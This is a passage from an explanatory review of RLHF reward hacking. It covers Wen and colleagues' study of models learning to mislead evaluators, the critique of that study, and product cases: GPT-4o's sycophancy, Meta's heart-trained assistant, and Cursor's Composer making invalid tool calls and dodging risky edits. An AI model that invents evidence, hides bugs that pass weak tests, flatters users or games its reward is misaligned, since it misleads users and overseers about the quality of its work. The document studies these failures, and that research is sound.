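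Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the results. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes for both versions. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The APPS result is statistically weaker, because it depends on ten people and its p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

### How the errors became convincing

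The QuALITY model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was often irrelevant or made no sense, and the model's arguments sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence supported them better. On a question about a proposal to shift funds towards open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. In other cases, the model quoted real passages selectively or hid a faulty step in a plausible chain of reasoning.

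On APPS, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

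The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators found them hard to read and relied more on tests, which the programs often passed. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Some of these changes, such as programs no longer crashing at the end of a list or arguments no longer contradicting themselves, would count as improvements in another context. Training removed the visible faults but left the hidden ones, much as it removed the visibly wrong answers in the invented example. The effect on APPS is also close to what training rewarded. A model that learns to write programs that pass easy tests should do well with people who write easy tests, although it never had access to the evaluators' own tests during training.

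These examples illustrate what fooled people but don't show how often each tactic occurred. Wen and colleagues chose them from the evaluators' written explanations.

### Training on true correctness, and a probe that failed

To test whether any further training would have made the wrong answers more convincing, the researchers also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards.

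That supports the claim that the choice of reward matters. But part of the difference on QuALITY arises because a reward for picking the right option gives the model no reason to argue well. Its arguments were unconvincing, so many evaluators answered "unsure", which counts as rejection. On APPS, where the program is the whole answer, people became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

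Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe of the model's internal activations. Researchers at Anthropic had used this kind of probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. Their probe scored 99.3% on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Even an improved version did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

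One plausible reason is that the two models fail differently. The sleeper agent switches between two trained behaviours, so its activations may well differ between the two. A model that writes a program with a hidden bug may have no internal sign that anything is wrong. If so, looking for signs of deception would be a poor way to catch rater exploitation.

### What the study implies for fresh labels

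None of the evaluators' verdicts were used in training. Each policy was trained once, against a fixed reward, and the people who labelled the reward models' data had never seen that policy's answers. The experiment therefore has no online feedback and can't show what happens when people rate each new version of a policy.

But the verdicts do show what new labels a developer would have received from these evaluators. The important quantity is how much more often people approve correct answers than wrong ones. The published rates allow a rough estimate of this difference, assuming that half of the QuALITY answers and 35% of the APPS programs were correct both before and after training, which is close to the accuracies reported for the starting models.

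| | Approval advantage of correct answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 14 points | −17 points |
| QuALITY, general | 18 points | 4 points |
| APPS | 36 points | 10 points |

With the task-specific reward, people ended up approving wrong answers more often than correct ones, so a second round of training on those labels would probably have made the problem worse. With the general reward, new labels would have carried almost no information about correctness. On APPS, people still favoured correct programs, so new labels might have helped, though much less than the same number of labels on the starting model's programs.

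This is still an inference. Raters in a real second round might compare two answers side by side, and a wrong argument may be less convincing next to a correct one. They might also become wary after seeing a few hundred invented quotations.

### The flaws in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at ICLR a year after the original paper. They had planned to build on the experiment, using AI feedback in place of human feedback. They accept that optimising for human approval creates incentives to mislead, and Carroll had worked on the simulated-user experiments of Williams and colleagues. But they argue that the study provides little evidence about ordinary RLHF with annotators.

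Rerunning the QuALITY training with the general reward reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained policy gave the same letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered "B" in 88.5% of cases, which Wen and colleagues had not known.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the length of the stories. During training, the code cut each one to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can handle at most 4,096 tokens, so some stories had to be cut, but by far less. GPT-4o judged that around 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

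The reward models scored each argument from only the question, the two options and the argument itself. Without the story, they couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. For most questions, the policy couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the policy could learn little besides how to sound right.

The people who provided the labels for the task-specific reward hadn't read the whole story either, but they had more help. They had a tool that checked quotations against the text, and in some conditions they heard from both sides of a debate.

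Chandna and colleagues say the original paper mentions none of this. That is slightly unfair about the reward model, because an appendix table lists its inputs and the story is not among them. But the table also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, and the main text describes a task based on long passages, so a reader would not have guessed that the policy trained on the first tenth of each story.

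The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code limited both problem descriptions and programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues found that about 30% of the descriptions lost their endings as a result (their summary says 35%). They suggest that the limit on programs may have encouraged dense code, which would also be harder to read.

### The corrected run

To test whether these flaws caused the result, Chandna and colleagues repeated the QuALITY training with the general reward and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. To fit the story, they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts much longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before choosing an option instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to follow the earlier debate study, including its marking of verified quotations.

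| Run | Story | Accuracy | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Llama 2) | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | about 52% → 50% | Rose |
| Corrected (Llama 3.1) | Complete for both | 49% → 72% | Rose |
| Corrected, with the cuts restored (Llama 3.1) | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Stayed near chance | No reward hacking, by their definition |

The corrected run is strong evidence against one of the original claims. With enough information, RLHF made this model much better at the task, so the lack of improvement in the original was probably due to the set-up. (The training curve starts lower, at 36%, partly because some early answers ran out of space before naming an option.)

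The third run counts against the critics' claim that the reward hacking in the original simulation was "entirely due to" the cut stories and the uninformed reward model. When they restored both flaws but kept their other changes, the reward hacking did not return, so the new model or the new instructions must have been enough to prevent it. They did not test these two changes separately, and each run needed eight A100 graphics processors for about three days. They reply that if changing the model or the instructions removes the effect, the original result was fragile anyway. That is a fair criticism, but it is different from their claim that the two flaws were entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

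They define reward hacking as a rising reward-model score with falling accuracy. The original claim was broader: answers become more convincing without becoming more correct. In the original run, accuracy fell by only about two points and was near chance both before and after. In the third run, accuracy also stayed near chance. Answers in that run could have become more convincing without meeting the definition, but only human judges could have detected this.

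The corrected run has the same gap. It reached 72% accuracy, but nobody measured how convincing the 28% of wrong answers were. Correctness and the false positive rate can rise together, as in the invented example. Chandna and colleagues argue that a policy must exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. But if the reward model has accurately learned people's mistakes, a policy can exploit those mistakes without exploiting any separate flaw in the reward model. Their experiment refutes the reported lack of improvement in correctness, but it doesn't show whether the false positive rate rose.

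### The original authors' reply

The critique first appeared on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, and that version includes a reply by the original authors. They say they intended the reward models to be flawed but did not intend the model to deceive people. The experiment used a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers give a known flaw to study its effects. They never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples, or rewarded deception directly.

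They say they left out the story to imitate real supervision, in which people with little time can't check a long document. They attribute the cuts to common training software, which truncates inputs, and say many companies lack the computing power for long inputs even if the leading laboratories have it. They regard intention as a matter of degree and stand by the claim that the sophistry was unintended.

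A reward model without the story is an extreme case, although the point about hurried raters has some merit, since people who never open a citation judge answers in much the same way. The study's evaluators had the story and could search it for three minutes, and before training they rejected more than half of the wrong answers. A developer imitating these evaluators would want a reward model that catches some invented quotations.

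The defence of the cuts is weaker. Truncation may be common, but a developer asking questions about a document would normally notice that the model receives only a tenth of it. A model organism with deliberate flaws is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to study standard practice and its stated contrast with work that induces the behaviour on purpose.

Still, the experiment may describe a real problem that should go by a different name. Models do get questions they can't answer, and raters do judge answers they can't check. When both happen, training can reward little except persuasiveness. The QuALITY runs show how much worse people's judgement can then get, but not how often the two conditions coincide in ordinary RLHF.

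### What survives for each task

The critics did not challenge the human measurements, which showed that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The flaws in training affect only the explanation for those models' behavior.

The claim that RLHF fails to improve correctness on QuALITY with the general reward does not hold under a better set-up. We don't know whether wrong answers would still become more convincing. Nobody has rerun the task-specific version, whose reward model was never given the story, even when it was trained on the human verdicts. That version is therefore no closer to ordinary practice than the general one, and the largest drop in people's ability to judge answers comes from the least realistic training.

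The critique applies less to the APPS result. Most problem descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running the program, so it carried some information about correctness. In the LessWrong version, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect on this task, but they did not rerun the training. The APPS experiment has other weaknesses: it had few evaluators, and the original researchers wrote the reward themselves. It shows that training on a rough copy of people's checks can produce programs that defeat those checks. Whether a reward model would learn an equally exploitable copy from human labels remains untested.

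No one seems to have repeated the human study with the corrected training, or the APPS experiment in any form. Related work gives some support to the original findings but does not replicate them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, while four kinds of misleading language became more common. On questions about politics, vague wording increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Technically true but misleading statements and unverified claims each increased by about 4%. These figures describe the wording of answers, not how often people accept false ones.

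The human study by Liang and colleagues comes closer. People who gave higher immediate ratings to the chatbot trained with hindsight also tended to get better outcomes (p = 0.0005), but the researchers found no significant relationship among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47). This resembles the fall in evaluators' accuracy on QuALITY and comes from an unrelated training set-up. But the group was small, so the failure to find a correlation is weak evidence that none exists.

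### What a decisive experiment would need

The quickest useful step would be to show people answers from the corrected QuALITY model before and after training. About 100 wrong answers from each version, mixed with as many correct ones, would usually be enough to detect a 20-point rise in the false positive rate. At three minutes each, the 400 answers would take 20 hours to judge.

A test of online feedback would have to be much larger. The policy would need enough information to do the task, and the reward model would need whatever the raters have. The task should have answers that experts can establish but that raters can't fully check in the time allowed. Developers would then train several groups of policies for, say, four rounds, with the same total number of labels in each group:

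| Group | Who labels | When |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary raters with a time limit | Before training only |
| B | Ordinary raters with a time limit | Every round, on the latest answers |
| C | Experts who check every answer carefully | Every round, on the latest answers |
| D | Ordinary raters who learn after each round which errors they approved | Every round, on the latest answers |

Comparing A with B would show what effect fresh labels have when raters are fallible. Comparing B with C would show how much of the remaining damage comes from rater error, since the reward models in both groups would be equally up to date. Group D would test whether exposure helps raters correct themselves.

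People who had never labelled anything for the experiment would have to judge the results, with a new group for each round and answers from all rounds mixed together. Otherwise a change in the raters could look like a change in the policy. The original raters should also periodically re-judge a fixed set of early answers to show whether their standards had changed. The analysis should report how often raters approved correct answers as well as wrong ones.

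The dispute over QuALITY shows why such a study would also need to test its own set-up. In the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, which Fluri co-supervised, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ask researchers studying human-like failures such as deception to vary their design choices and rule out simpler explanations. In one test, they scored the same model outputs with different AI judges and cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. For QuALITY, the simpler explanation was that the policy had no way of knowing the answer. Testing a person or a strong model on exactly the policy's input would have revealed this before training began.

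The amount of judging required is probably the main reason nobody has run the full experiment. Detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 50% takes about 390 wrong answers per policy, or 780 judgements if half of the answers are correct. With four groups, four rounds and three training runs of each, the judging alone would take almost 1,900 hours, compared with 150 for Wen and colleagues' whole human study. Evaluating only the first and last rounds would halve that time, but it wouldn't show what matters most for group B, which is whether the false positive rate climbs steadily or rises and then falls as raters catch on.

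## What happened when products learned from user reactions and votes

Products that learn from their users are the closest thing to that experiment outside a laboratory. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each described training a model on users' reactions, and developers have tested hundreds of models using Chatbot Arena's public votes before releasing them. These accounts are less rigorous than a study, but they involve real users who had no instructions on how to rate.

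Each time, the feedback rewarded something the company didn't want. Sometimes users liked answers that served them badly. In other cases their reactions were reasonable, but the company made a mistake in turning those reactions into a score.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. By Sunday the company had decided that the update was a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

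OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, describes a model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes to the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

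A new signal doesn't need much weight to do this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.1 points below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. Once the thumbs signal has more than a sixth of the total weight, the flattering answer wins. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.)

OpenAI knew that it had added the thumbs signal, that its tests before launch had looked good and that the released model was sycophantic. It presents the link between the new signal and the sycophancy as a belief, calling its explanation an "early assessment" and saying that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Training the same update again without the thumbs signal would have tested the explanation, but the company doesn't report doing so.

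The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out three days earlier and states the cause more definitely. It attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and mentions no other cause. It also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, so these ratings may have influenced earlier versions too.

### Why the tests before launch missed it

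Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the results are compared with the old one's. The measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The model in the April update had been trained to earn thumbs-ups, so the test judged it partly on the same signal. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against evaluating a model with the raters who trained it, and such an A/B test comes close to doing that even if the individual users are new.

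OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable metrics and launched it.

Users then exposed the problem, which other users had helped to hide. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, reports that people complained about the model's obsequiousness, and OpenAI lists user feedback among the things it monitored over the weekend. It doesn't explain why people liked the same product in the A/B test. Perhaps people enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many answers. This is consistent with OpenAI's admission, in the shorter account, that it neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Or perhaps most users continued to like the model,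 and the A/B test's average was correct but hid a minority who didn't. Laboratory studies of agreement bias make this second explanation quite plausible.

The warning came from complaints and close reading, which the training reward did not include. There is no reason to think the flattery would have gone away if OpenAI had collected another weekend of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and trained on them.

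After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to give more weight to hands-on testers' doubts. It also planned to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results were good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before launch. These measures can serve as outside checks on user feedback. The company's other main promise, to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in its feedback, is less clearly a remedy. It should help with flattery that people tire of, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a model that took their side, and such users could stay satisfied for a long time.

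### Hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is easier to learn from because Han and colleagues changed only the weight given to P[Love], the model that predicts hearts. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each with a different weight on P[Love], and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

They had some reason to choose hearts. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A share ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This doesn't show that earning hearts makes anyone stay, because cheerful people who enjoy chatting to an assistant probably do both. P[Love] also predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained on hearts, its average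 score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

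Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The increase is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The P[Love] score rose by 18% and 33% in the two heart-trained versions, slightly more than hearts did, though the difference is within the margin of error. So the training worked in the sense that users liked the replies more.

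Users tend to give hearts as they leave, so the models trained on hearts learned to say goodbye even when no one was leaving. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. One model answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Another said goodbye after every message from a user who was typing gibberish.

Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the version with the heavier weight. That seems to understate the problems with the lighter version. Its goodbyes had nearly tripled, it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the reply to the greeting is one of their examples of its behaviour.

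### Did users misjudge anything?

The goodbyes look more like the reward model's mistake than the users'. Someone who puts a heart on a farewell is ending a pleasant chat, not asking for shorter ones, but the label fits both readings. Hahm and colleagues' labels were ambiguous in the same way, since they fitted both a preference for good answers and a preference for the word "AI". Reactions to the new versions would probably have corrected the mistake, because users are unlikely to reward a goodbye in the middle of a conversation. Nobody knows, because Meta fitted P[Love] once and didn't retrain it on those reactions.

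The goodbyes also explain very little of the gain. Replies containing "bye" became about two percentage points more common. Even if users had given these replies hearts at twice the usual rate, that would account for only about two points of the 28% increase. Most of the rest presumably came from a bubblier tone, which Han and colleagues considered the most visible change. Reply length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

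The warmer tone is harder to classify, because giving people a warmer assistant isn't a trick if they enjoy it. But the helpfulness score, which comes from a model of trained annotators' preferences, fell by 0.25 points. If that score follows the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would choose the baseline's answer over the heavily heart-trained one about 56% of the time. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so a policy could raise its P[Love] score without getting anything right. Collecting new hearts would have shown that users liked the tone, but it wouldn't have revealed the drop in helpfulness.

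The researchers found the problems by reading replies and counting words, and they responded by keeping the weight on hearts low. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score, which would stop a model from sacrificing helpfulness to get more hearts, but they leave that for later work.

### Composer and its five-hour cycle

Cursor's code editor includes Composer, a model that edits a programmer's files. The company infers whether an edit was good from what the programmer does next, without asking for feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor turns these reactions into a reward, updates the model and checks the result against its own benchmarks. Cursor releases the new version if nothing has become much worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

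The speed has a purpose. Feedback on the current model's own output is the fresh kind, and Jackson and colleagues say that learning from an older version's output would make over-optimisation more likely. They report the following changes from an A/B test with Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

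The company published this account on its own blog, without giving the number of users or margins of error. The changes are plausible, but small enough that both the source and the missing figures matter.

Cursor also describes two exploits. Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Suppose success earns one point and failure loses one. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success is then worth −0.4 points on average, while making an invalid call is worth zero. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

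The other exploit was to ask questions. Part of the reward came from the quality of Composer's edits, so the model couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. When an edit looked risky, it asked the programmer to clarify the request. That is often the right thing to do, but the reward never made asking too many questions worse than editing. The editing rate would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

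This second exploit also makes the headline figure harder to interpret. For example, if programmers keep the model's edits on 90% of 80 easy tasks and half of 20 risky ones, they keep 82 of 100 edits. If the model stops attempting the risky tasks, the share kept rises to 90%, but the number of useful edits falls to 72. A higher share of kept edits means little unless the model is still making as many edits. The published results don't include the editing rate from the same test.

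### Is an exploit a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk when a model learns from live users, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real programmers will object if the code doesn't work, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report for the training system.

In both of Cursor's exploits, engineers found a fault in the reward and repaired it. Neither exploit fooled anybody. A programmer whose assistant made a broken tool call had no reason to approve of it, but Cursor's data pipeline dropped the case. The questions worked because the reward was based on edits, and the questions made none. In both cases the training reward did not match what users thought, and users' judgement could still show that the reward was wrong.

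The argument includes the condition that the reward must capture what users want. Even that isn't quite enough when users are mistaken about what they are getting. Users keep code with a hidden bug and don't complain about it, so it counts as a success. Some of the incorrect programs in Wen and colleagues' study had hidden bugs like this.

Bugs that surface late make the problem worse. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer mostly gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a bug surfaces after a month, Cursor could have released as many as 144 further versions by then, each trained on data in which the buggy edit and others like it counted as good. Someone would also have to work out that the model wrote the bug and tell Cursor.

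Still, programming is one of the better places to try this. Much bad code fails the first time it runs, and whether a programmer keeps an edit is better evidence of its quality than whether they liked the look of it. This gives users a little of the hindsight that Liang and colleagues simulated. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer and clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will then judge finished work. That seems right for mistakes that are visible in the result, but a longer task also gives the user more code to check.

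### Choosing models by public vote

Chatbot Arena ranks models but does not train them. It fits the Bradley-Terry formula to visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous models. A high rank is good publicity, so a developer with several versions of a model has a reason to enter them all and release the one voters prefer. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers. The operators, who called themselves LMArena for a time, have counted more than 300 pre-release tests of models.

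The best-known case is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, a version labelled "experimental", different from the one Meta had released to the public, ranked second on LMArena behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena added the public version, it ranked 32nd, according to a social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

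Meta said that it tries out many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. The benchmark's operators replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced by the blogger Willison, 2025). They also updated their rules. Three weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could get near the top (quoted by Willison).

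Models on the leaderboard are often only a few points apart, so a gap of thirty places may reflect a small difference in score. The rankings also don't show whether the experimental version was wrong more often than the public one. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells data labelled by people it selects, so it has an interest in finding that the public votes badly. The figure is also suspiciously high. Random votes would differ from a careful judge's about half the time, so either the votes in the sample carried no information or the reviewers were partly disagreeing about taste.

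### Luck and taste

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they disclose this. Their main criticism is that a developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will look better than it is.

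To demonstrate this, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. In a reply to the paper, Arena (the operators' current name) objected that the two scores have overlapping margins of error. The margins do overlap, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide about a quarter of the time. Singh and colleagues were making much the same point. Because the copies were identical, the gap could only be due to chance, and a developer who may publish the higher score benefits from it.

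The two sides disagree about how much testing several versions of a model can raise the best score by luck. One passage of the paper by Singh and colleagues says that testing ten versions in a simulation raised the best score by about 100 points, while another gives about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena replied that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning just under 52% of the time, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%. Arena adds that the advantage disappears as people vote on the released model.

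Arena is right about luck, because a lucky score doesn't survive a few thousand new votes. But the versions a developer tests usually differ, and some really are more popular. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model that had looked equally promising in their internal tests, and these scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena regards finding the more popular version as a service to everyone, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model.

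That is true if popular models are better. But if voters overrate cheerful, well-formatted answers, new votes will confirm the inflated score instead of correcting it.

### Training on the votes' data

Singh and colleagues then tested what a developer could gain by training on data from Chatbot Arena. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model three times, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from the site. As that share increased, the win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. The corresponding scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training with 70% Arena data therefore more than doubled the ArenaHard win rate without improving the MMLU score.

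The experiment is good evidence that access to the site's data helps a model on the site's prompts. Its evidence about voters' mistakes is weak because, as Arena points out, no voters took part and GPT-4o was the judge. The model may have improved because it had practised on the right sort of question, since 7.3% of the site's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. A short course of fine-tuning on chat is also unlikely to raise MMLU scores much, so the MMLU results are not good evidence that the model learned to charm voters.

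### Taking style out of the score

The operators had been worrying about their voters' taste since well before Llama 4. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the two answers to the formula that produces the rankings:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z$$

Here β is a model's strength, z measures how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold type and lists, and γ is how much each difference sways voters. The length difference is divided by the combined length, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Because β and γ are estimated together from the votes, a model that wins mainly by writing more will have a lower β than its win rate suggests.

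Length mattered far more than the other features. With the effect of style removed, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

In 2025 Arena's operators extended the method to emojis and tone, using another language model to grade each answer from very negative to very positive. They reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the model to insult them. Under this correction, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the rankings, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

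The operators acknowledge that their analysis is observational, so it does not prove that voters were wrong. Longer answers may win because they contain more of what people wanted, in which case the correction penalises substance along with style. Testing this would require showing voters the same content at different lengths, and Li and colleagues say they hope to run randomised trials of this sort.

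The correction also covers only the features that somebody thought to measure. It can't adjust for false claims that sound right, because nobody has marked which claims are false. It also leaves the votes themselves unchanged, so a model trained on the raw votes will still learn the voters' taste in full. A developer who aims for the corrected ranking can look for something else that voters overrate. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant switched tactics in a similar way when a filter blocked its first one.

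After the criticism, Arena planned to label some scores "provisional". If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the label would stay until the released model had 2,000 new votes, which is a sensible way to reduce the effect of luck on the score.

### The exploits nobody counted

The exploits in these accounts were easy to see once somebody looked. The flattery was blatant, the farewells contained the word "bye", Composer's editing rate fell and Maverick used a lot of emojis. Wrong answers that users believe are harder to detect because they leave no such obvious signs.

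Suppose convincing errors rise from 2% of an assistant's answers to 4%, replacing correct answers. If users approve of 90% of convincing errors and 80% of correct answers, as in the invented example, overall approval rises by 0.2 percentage points. A company tracking thumbs-up ratings would see no problem and might take the change for a very small improvement.

Companies can report only the exploits they find, and they choose which of those to publish. Cursor described faults it had already fixed. OpenAI published its accounts after people had complained and it had withdrawn the update. Readers therefore cannot tell from such accounts how often products exploit their users' mistakes, or whether the obvious cases are typical.

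These cases also provide little evidence about causes. OpenAI had changed several things at once, and Cursor didn't publish a comparison between live feedback and the same amount of training without it. Only Meta varied the user signal alone and used a proper control group. It measured hearts, safety and helpfulness scores, but didn't have anyone check how many answers were true.

There is even less evidence about repeated rounds. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Meta trained on one batch of old hearts. Cursor has run many rounds, but its engineers changed the reward whenever they found a fault, so the repairs came from people watching the system as well as from the feedback. The 15 versions described by Nie and colleagues are still the longest documented series, but their goal was engagement, so they provide little evidence about correctness.
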